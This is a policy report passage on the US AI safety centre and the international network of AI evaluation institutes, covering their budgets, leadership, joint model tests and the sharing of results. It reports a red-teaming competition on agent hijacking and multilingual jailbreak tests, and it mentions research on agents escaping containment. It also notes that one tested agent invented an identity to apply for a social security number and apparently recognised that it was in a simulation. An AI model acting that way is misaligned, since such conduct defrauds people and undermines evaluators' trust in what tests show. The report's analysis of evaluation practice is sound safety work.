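### Budget, directors and the House bill

The centre does all this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is very little for the duties Lutnick gave it.

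Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns became director in April 2026, but the White House forced him out four days later because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report in The Hill that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been the centre's acting director.

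Besides the disruption it caused, Burns's removal may make it harder for the centre to hire people who understand frontier models, since many of them have worked for the companies that build those models or have other ties to them. An evaluator's links to a company whose models the centre tests are a legitimate concern. But if the White House objected to Anthropic because of its quarrel with the administration, someone with ties to a friendlier company would not face the same objection.

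The centre also seemed to be losing influence. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, although vulnerabilities in AI systems are one of the centre's main subjects.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

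After the committee approved it, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte spoke of settling the amount of funding once the bill was ready for a House vote. Even if it passed, the bill would only authorise the funding, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately each year. Obernolte was also drafting a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would combine the centre's legal status with provisions overriding many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is much more contentious than funding a testing centre, so putting them in one bill could make it harder to pass the part the committee had agreed on.

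### The end of public reports

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out after that. It is dated 8 July but includes a figure for Z.ai's market value on 17 July. The instruction may not have covered Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote, in the article ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

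The centre has stopped publishing evaluations that show how particular models performed, but some of its other work is still public. Scale published DualChem's overall results in October, and the centre has released a draft guide to uplift studies.

The centre has sound reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could help someone make one, and companies may share less if they expect the centre to publish it. But the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that the centre can publish scores and methods without the dangerous answers.

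The administration has been secretive about other AI testing too. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

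### Independence or influence?

The November article also reported, citing two former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The centre formally remains part of NIST, so the change concerns who sees its findings first and who can influence them.

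Critics fear that the administration could politicise decisions on subjects such as cyber security and biological weapons, or that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy in the public's interest. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the White House has already removed a director over his ties to a company, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results in terms that the staff had avoided.

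Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable hope for an office with a small budget, an acting director and no part in Gold Eagle. Trump has been taking more interest in the subject. In September he asked leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep to the pact. The centre would be an obvious choice to do the checking, since it already tests their models.

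Both sides could be right, because the centre could gain influence inside the government while losing credibility outside it. Regularly publishing its results for American models would reduce that conflict, because outsiders could compare them with other evaluators' findings, as they can with the British and American results for GLM-5.2. While the reports stay private, companies cannot use them to choose an AI model, and Congress cannot easily tell whether the White House has influenced them.

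## What has happened to the international network of institutes?

The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten founding members still belong. Their joint work is mostly about how to run sound tests, and they leave each government to decide what the results mean. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

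### The new name and purpose

The members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego, which the American centre hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Britain became Network Coordinator; the US institute had been the first chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That does not explain why the members removed "safety", which the regulatory news service MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

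In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the members said their institutes would advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions to minimise harm. They now give a narrower purpose, to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating" what advanced AI can do.

The largest omission is reducing risks. The 2024 statement covered both risks and ways to mitigate them, but the new purpose covers only measurement. Faked images and voices were one of three priority topics at the first meeting, with a joint research agenda and dedicated funding, but the guidance from later meetings doesn't mention them. The members had also promised to engage countries in every region and at every level of development. They still want evaluators to consider different languages and cultures, but the Network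 has admitted no new members in two years.

The network's members have become less certain about how to assess risk. In its fact sheet on their first meeting, NIST announced that the members had agreed on a shared scientific basis for assessing risks, and listed six qualities an assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible. A year later, the members listed as an open question whether an evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur.

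The members gave up ambitions more than commitments. The 2024 statement qualified each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no government had promised anything specific.

### The British and American accounts

Britain and the United States describe the network very differently. In the British press release, Narayan said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, then the institute's interim director, argued that governments have to evaluate advanced AI globally because companies develop and deploy it around the world.

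Two months later, NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests. NIST also credited the centre with founding the Network and did not mention Britain's role as coordinator.

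Both accounts can be true, since a government can join a technical group for its own political reasons. Nothing in the guidance the members have agreed on is distinctively American or directed against any country. But the United States has had a good deal of influence over the content, even though Britain coordinates the group. NIST said the members' consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, and the Network's first best-practice document builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and refers readers to it throughout.

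### Three joint tests

The members completed three joint tests before the renaming, all mainly about method, so in that respect the new name describes what they were already doing.

In the first test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The table shows the percentage scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

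| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in the maths scores had largely technical causes. The three teams shared their code and read one another's transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

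The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the American team chose to have the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but someone who saw only the numbers might think they came from three different models.

The second test dealt with safeguards in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) presented the first results on 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle's speech in Munich. Singapore's staff tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes had helped to produce more than 6,000 new translated prompts for these languages, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another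 model graded the answers, and people at the participating institutes who knew the languages checked its grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. The human reviewers found errors in the automated grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The institutes concluded that literal translation isn't enough and that people still need to check the automated grader.

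The second test also had a cyber security part, in which British staff ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a benchmark that France had developed. Japan and South Korea provided translations, and the United States contributed input and analysis. This time the testers agreed on their prompts before they started, so they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards.

### Testing agents

The third test, published in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, was the largest. It examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the nine participants. The American centre had led the first test and helped with the second. The third was published six weeks after Lutnick announced the centre's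 new mission. It is unclear why the United States did not take part, but it was still in the Network, since it hosted the San Diego meeting that December.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on fraud and leaks. The testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but tested for agent hijacking. In a third group, the user meant no harm, but a careless agent could still cause it. For example, the user asked the agent to post the tweets in a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

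On average, the agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks. In the second test, where models only had to answer questions, the best results had reached 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, though they caution that the models and tasks were different.

The pass rates combine safety with competence, so a pass rate of 23% does not mean that an agent caused harm in the other 77% of cases. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third group of tasks, if it could not get its tools to work. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

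Some agents also appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers cannot easily tell whether that agent would have refused in real life. The institutes concluded that they need more realistic tools and should examine each step an agent takes as well as the outcome.

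Two other models judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

For the cyber security part, staff from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found faults in their own virtual machines, which had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

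### Who did the testing?

The work was not evenly shared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the second test as an "extractive" collaboration from Kenya's point of view. Singapore ran the models on its own platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section about them. It did not choose the models or define the measures, and it had no documented right to repeat the evaluation.

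This is a fair description of who controlled the test, although Vij and colleagues add that the participants discussed the definitions of safety together and changed the review process as a result. Kenya had a larger part in the third test, where it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them and helped analyse the cyber security transcripts, but Singapore still ran the main tests. Having one team run them is convenient, because in the first joint test three teams with three setups got three different scores. But a member that only translates and reviews does not learn to run its own evaluations, and the Network had promised in 2024 to help more countries take part in the science.

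None of the three tests covered chemical or biological weapons, which are first on the British government's list of risks. The first two used only open-weight models, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. The tests show that the members can work together on testing methods, but do not show whether they would share an unreleased model or a dangerous result.

### The San Diego consensus

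In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, and test it accordingly;
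- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them;
- report uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members had already learned the third principle from the first joint test and the last principle from the second. Most of the others are ordinary good scientific practice, but they are worth writing down because companies and outside evaluators often report a single score with little explanation of how they got it.

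The members also listed five open questions. One was whether evaluators should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. The others were what to prioritise when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

The American centre had endorsed the principle of transparency, but by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its evaluations. In July 2026, the Canadian institute proposed rules for what evaluators should publish. Its paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but for withholding details of successful jailbreaks and test questions on weapons and cyberattacks. Neither this proposal nor the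 principles are binding, and the Network has no means of enforcing them.

### The Seoul best-practice document

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first full guidance document, written for outside organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments.

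The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers one kind of test, in which software or another model grades the answers to an existing set of questions. For example, it recommends always scoring every model the same way, but says the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best that each model can do. The American staff could therefore reasonably use Z.ai's own prompt when they tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics.

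The guidance also warns against the common mistake of refining a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. An evaluator with 200 questions, for example, might use 4 to see how the model tends to answer and 146 to compare prompts and settings. They would then run the chosen prompt on the 50 unused questions and report that result.

The precaution is needed because a prompt can get the best score by luck. Suppose the model would answer 60% of such questions correctly with any of 20 prompts. On 50 questions, chance would typically move its score by about 7 percentage points in either direction. If the evaluator tried all 20 prompts on those questions, and chance affected each score independently, the best score would average about 73%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 13 points. On new questions, the model's score with the same prompt would be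 around 60%.

This is useful advice for a new evaluator, but the document leaves out most of the methods that made government institutes distinctive. It excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies, assessments by specialists, most questions specific to agents, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user). An institute needs these methods to study weapons and loss of control. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although that was one of the Network's four priorities in 2024.

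The members say they may cover some of these subjects later, and will turn to agents next. The Seoul document already has one piece of advice that applies to agents, which is to disable internet access during a test unless it is essential, because models may look up the answers. The incidents of that summer were a stronger reason for this precaution.

### The members' mandates

The members can agree more easily on how to grade a test than on what to do about the result, partly because their institutes have such different jobs. The table compares the institutes, counting only the legal powers over AI developers that each institute itself holds.

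| Member | Body | Host | Legal powers | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | Safety |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) | None | Safety |
| European Union | AI Office, which has a safety unit | European Commission | Can demand information and access to models, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines | Safety |
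| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | National defence secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | None; not a legal entity | Security, after "evaluation" |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | An agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | None | Safety |
| Kenya | No institute named in the joint tests | Unclear | None known | Neither |
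| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | None | Safety |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | A research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | None | Safety |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as of December 2025 | None | Security |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, CAISSI since | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None | Neither in the name; security in the evaluations |

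The EU is the clear exception on powers, because the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

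These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office can require OpenAI to provide a model, which British and American staff can only request.

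In practice the AI Office still prefers to ask companies to cooperate rather than compel them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", and says the AI Office might use its powers where those discussions are not sufficient. But a company that knows it could be fined has more reason to cooperate. Companies developing the most advanced models must also notify the Commission while they are still building them, so the AI Office can learn about a model well before its launch.

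The Network's technical work matters more in the EU than elsewhere for the same reason. The code of practice that most of these companies have signed requires their evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the members agree on what makes an evaluation valid, the AI Office could use that agreement when judging whether a company has met its obligations, while in other countries the agreement would remain advice.

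### INESIA and the defence secretariat

France's institute has the closest formal link to national security. The government launched the institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025 under two bodies: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The national metrology laboratory (LNE, 2025) says the institute's purpose is to ensure national security in AI and build the public trust needed for wide adoption. Two weeks later, the British government gave much the same reasons for renaming its own institute.

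INESIA is a partnership between LNE, the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. As Inria's staff explain in *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality, so its members provide the people and the expertise. LNE alone had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. The arrangement let France start with experienced testers, though outsiders may find it harder to see who is responsible for a decision.

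The word *sécurité* in INESIA's name is weak evidence of a focus on security, because French speakers often use it for both safety and security. The official French name of Canada's AI Safety Institute contains the same word. INESIA's place under the defence secretariat is much better evidence of its priorities.

### Did the new names spread?

No other member has replaced "safety" with "security", as Britain did, or with "standards" and "innovation", as the United States did. France chose its name before either renaming. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, after both renamings, and called it a safety institute. It still used that name in July 2026, when it contributed to the Seoul guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

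The Asian institutes kept "safety" in their names but still did work that Britain would now call security. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and agent hijacking, which count as security because the harm is deliberate. Its staff also tested whether agents leak private data by mistake, which counts as safety.

Only the Network's name changed in the American direction, though the members chose different words from the American ones. Neither government has said who proposed "measurement", but all ten members could accept it despite their different aims. The European Commission needs reliable tests to enforce its law, while the American centre has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Both can endorse a guide to separating practice questions from final ones without agreeing on regulation.

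## Which tasks can security-minded institutes share?

The Network's joint exercises left out the tests that institutes with a security mission care most about, those of unreleased models and of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Friendly governments have good reasons to want each other's results, but secrecy rules, companies' confidentiality, the danger of the results themselves, and the advantage of learning about a flaw first all hinder sharing.

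### Classification and originator control

A government classifies information when it thinks disclosure would damage national security. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. A foreign institute can receive it only if the two governments have agreed to protect each other's secrets and the institute has cleared staff and secure systems.

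Even then, the institute cannot pass the information on freely. Under originator control, whoever supplies secret information decides who else may see it. If the American centre gives Britain a classified finding about a model, British staff cannot forward it to France without American permission, and the same usually applies to a British report that draws on it. The rule makes governments more willing to share, because they keep control of what they hand over, but the supplier has to approve every new recipient.

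No single agreement lets all ten members exchange secrets. Without one, they need agreements covering 45 separate pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and an eleventh member would add ten more. Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes New Zealand, covers the six pairs among Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the other 39 pairs can exchange secrets under other agreements, for example as NATO allies.

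Before the Network first met, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested that institutes might do best to share methods for evaluating national security risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). CSIS also warned that the law might prevent members from sharing sensitive information about models.

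### Company confidentiality

The British and American institutes depend on developers' consent, so a developer that thinks an institute shares too much can stop supplying models or information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that the institute might not know what to ask for.

Adan and colleagues add that companies may be less willing to sign testing agreements if they expect many others to see the results. Competitors could learn from a test result that a company is about to launch a model and how good it will be. Security clearances do not solve this, because the company's worry is commercial.

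But companies also have reasons to want some sharing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the institutes will need secure systems for exchanging information, and that nobody will want many tailored access arrangements or repeated requests for the same evidence. A developer might well prefer to have one trusted institute test its model and send the others a summary, as long as the developer had a say in its contents.

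### Results that would help an attacker

Some results are dangerous even if they are neither state secrets nor company property. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers look for the best way to extract the relevant knowledge, and a malicious person could use the same method. Thurnherr adds that even a leaked result might help such a person by pointing them towards an approach they had not thought promising.

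In a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. At least one attack worked on each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack on the most robust model is therefore especially worth sharing with other developers, who could then defend against it, but a leak could endanger the users of many other models.

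The British and American institutes helped to analyse the competition. The partners published the overall findings, and Gray Swan agreed to give the American centre the data, including the participants' attack strategies. Canada's institute recommends a similar division. In its proposal, ISED sets out separately what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It suggests that evaluators could securely send jailbreak methods to the Network's members. For a dataset about weapons, evaluators could describe how they built it and perhaps give a few made-up examples, without releasing the questions.

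However, each additional institute that receives a document makes a leak more likely. If ten institutes each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

### The advantage of knowing first

Governments that trust each other with secrets may still each want to be the first to learn about a software flaw. If a new model is good at finding such flaws, the first country to use it can repair its own systems before others can attack them. An intelligence agency may also want to exploit a flaw for spying, which works only until the target fixes it.

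In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. One official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

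Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the British institute. The US administration had been controlling access more widely for some time. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

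The other three obstacles do not explain the request, because Britain belongs to Five Eyes and leading developers had long let its institute test their models before release. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the dispute showed that a developer's consent may not be enough for such testing to go ahead.

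Going first is less of an advantage for common commercial software than for systems that a government built for itself, because a commercial supplier that fixes a flaw normally sends the fix to customers everywhere.

### What a security mission makes easier

A security mission also gives an institute access to existing channels. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies exchange threat intelligence and issue joint guidance, according to Alston Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. On 22 June 2026, their leaders jointly warned about frontier AI in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

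Britain and Canada plan to use these channels for AI. In October 2026 they renewed a partnership they had announced in 2024 as the Science of AI Safety Partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to share more information, including "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership now has "security" in its title, although Canada's institute still has "safety" in its name.

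Staff with security clearances are useful because many test results need an expert to interpret them. An evaluator without a clearance can report that a model gave a worrying answer about a weapon, but may not be able to ask a government laboratory whether the answer is right. If two institutes have cleared staff, they can check each other's judgement of such answers.

A security mission may also attract money, though the evidence is mixed. CSIS put the British institute's budget at about £50 million a year in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) put it at £66 million by January 2026, and ministers have since promised more. But the American centre has an equally clear security mission and a far smaller budget. Ministers also take an interest in work that isn't labelled "security". In September 2026, Canada's AI minister convened his counterparts from like-minded countries to discuss cooperation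 on AI safety.

These benefits do not reach the whole Network, because six of its members are outside Five Eyes. Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership, in which countries with established institutes would have full access to shared resources and need strong cyber security. Basing the top tier on intelligence ties would exclude Singapore, which led much of the joint testing, and France, whose institute answers partly to its national defence secretariat.

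### A framework for deciding what to share

For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr proposes asking whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share it with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, they should not, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. The remaining cases need individual decisions.

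| Thurnherr's group | Examples | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | The whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods, early research results, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release | Decided case by case |
| "High Trust" | Access to unreleased models, test results shared before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | At most a few trusted allies |

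The framework is a sensible starting point, but it treats Britain and the United States as well-informed members deciding what to share with the other eight. In September 2026, however, Britain was among the countries waiting for access.

### Common measurement methods

To agree on methods, members have to exchange definitions, software, report formats and statistical rules, which are safe to share with almost anyone. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval). For a model that answers 87 correctly, the range would be about 79% to 92%. Two institutes that got 83% and 87% for the same model might think they disagreed, when the difference could easily be due to chance. Requiring everyone to report these ranges would prevent this misunderstanding without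 helping an attacker.

The Network can do this task without legal powers, as its members showed when they agreed on the Seoul guidance. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* lists the earliest institutes' core functions as research, standards and cooperation, so this task is close to their ordinary work. CSIS had also advised the Network to start with common methods, because more ambitious projects would need a shared vocabulary.

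Testing methods become sensitive when they include instructions for getting weapons knowledge out of a particular model. Members can still agree on a test's general design, such as how many people an uplift study needs, and leave the test questions to institutes with the right experts.

### Joint tests of released models

For these tests, members exchange code, settings, transcripts and scores. All ten members can usually see the scores, but details of successful attacks should go only to the developer and a few trusted bodies. Members can test open-weight models freely and closed models through the developer's public service, but they need the developer's help to test a closed model without its usual safeguards. Thurnherr puts detailed results in the "Gray Area" even after a model's release, because publishing them could damage an institute's relationship with the developer.

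The Network does not need legal powers for this either, but its members seem less enthusiastic than before. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise since the one in July 2025, which the United States missed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the Americans withdrew from joint testing commitments and that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". That assessment is fair for joint testing but less so for methods, which the members have continued to develop. "Withdrew" is also too strong, since no member had promised joint tests and the United States remains in the Network.

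The centre's work with Britain on the hijacking competition suggests that it is still willing to study released models with a foreign partner, though it may prefer to choose that partner itself.

### Joint tests of unreleased models

An institute that joins a test of an unreleased model needs access to the model, or at least to the results before launch. The developer has to agree, and the White House may have to as well. Even the British and American institutes were cautious about this in 2024. In their agreement, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, they planned at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model".

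The network has no legal powers, so it cannot guarantee joint tests. Even the US government depends on developers' cooperation, because its framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Two institutes can still test a model together if the developer and both governments agree, but they cannot promise that the other eight members can take part.

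Those members could settle for getting the results after launch. Adan and colleagues see value in this, because institutes without access would still learn about the risks. But a developer can release a model in many countries on the same day, so a health ministry that hears about a danger a month later has lost the time it needed to prepare.

### Warnings about threats and vulnerabilities

A good warning contains what the recipient needs to act and little else. If a model has a flaw, its developer needs the details to repair it. If a model has found a flaw in ordinary software, the software's supplier needs the details, and its customers then need the fix. An institute may be the first to discover the problem, but the Network's members are often not the right recipients for such details.

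General warnings are easy to share. In their June statement, the Five Eyes agencies said that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years. The statement contains nothing attackers could exploit, but it also doesn't identify which systems defenders need to repair.

The United States has issued some warnings alone. In September 2026, three American agencies said that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. NSA (2026) lists this advisory alongside the joint statement from June. Two warnings are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense because all five countries have hospitals and banks to protect from cyberattacks, whereas the distillation campaigns were aimed at American companies.

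The US government has built a national clearinghouse for specific flaws, Gold Eagle, which gathers findings from government and industry. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) names no foreign government among the participants. The administration had not said who would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and any foreign partner would want to know both before contributing. In October, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The US government should therefore learn about more incidents, but it is unclear whether its allies will.

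Experts think better information sharing is worth the effort. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks it second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It recommends that governments and developers exchange information about near misses and practical lessons as well as attacks, perhaps through a dedicated centre like those in other high-risk industries. How to do this is still partly a research question. Canada's institute planned to fund work on how developers, users and regulators could share information about vulnerabilities, according to The Logic.

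The Network can already handle general warnings, but members would need a secure channel for urgent and specific ones, and rules about what recipients may do with the contents. Adan and colleagues suggested a system like the one that financial intelligence units, which investigate money laundering, use to exchange information. Members could set this up without any power over developers, but their governments would have to accept binding rules on secrecy.

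### Research on loss of control

Researchers who study loss of control need to exchange experimental designs, results, ways of monitoring and containing agents, and accounts of real incidents. Most of this involves no weapons knowledge or state secrets, so they can share it with all ten members and usually with the public. Governments also gain little by keeping it secret, because an AI system that escapes its operators' control in one country can attack computers in another.

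Some members already cooperate on the subject. Canada's institute signed a partnership with the British one in July 2025 to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations. The incidents that summer, including the British institute's own, showed why evaluators need such infrastructure.

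Some of the research is hard to share. Thurnherr notes that work on making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, so a company may want to keep it from competitors. A detailed account of how an agent broke out of a test environment could help someone build an agent to do the same. And if governments start to treat misaligned models as insider threats, they may classify work that researchers now publish.

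The institutes can do most of the research through a network without legal powers. They would need more than that to find out what happens inside companies, where a loss of control could well begin, because they mostly depend on developers to tell them.

### A hypothetical case: serious biological uplift

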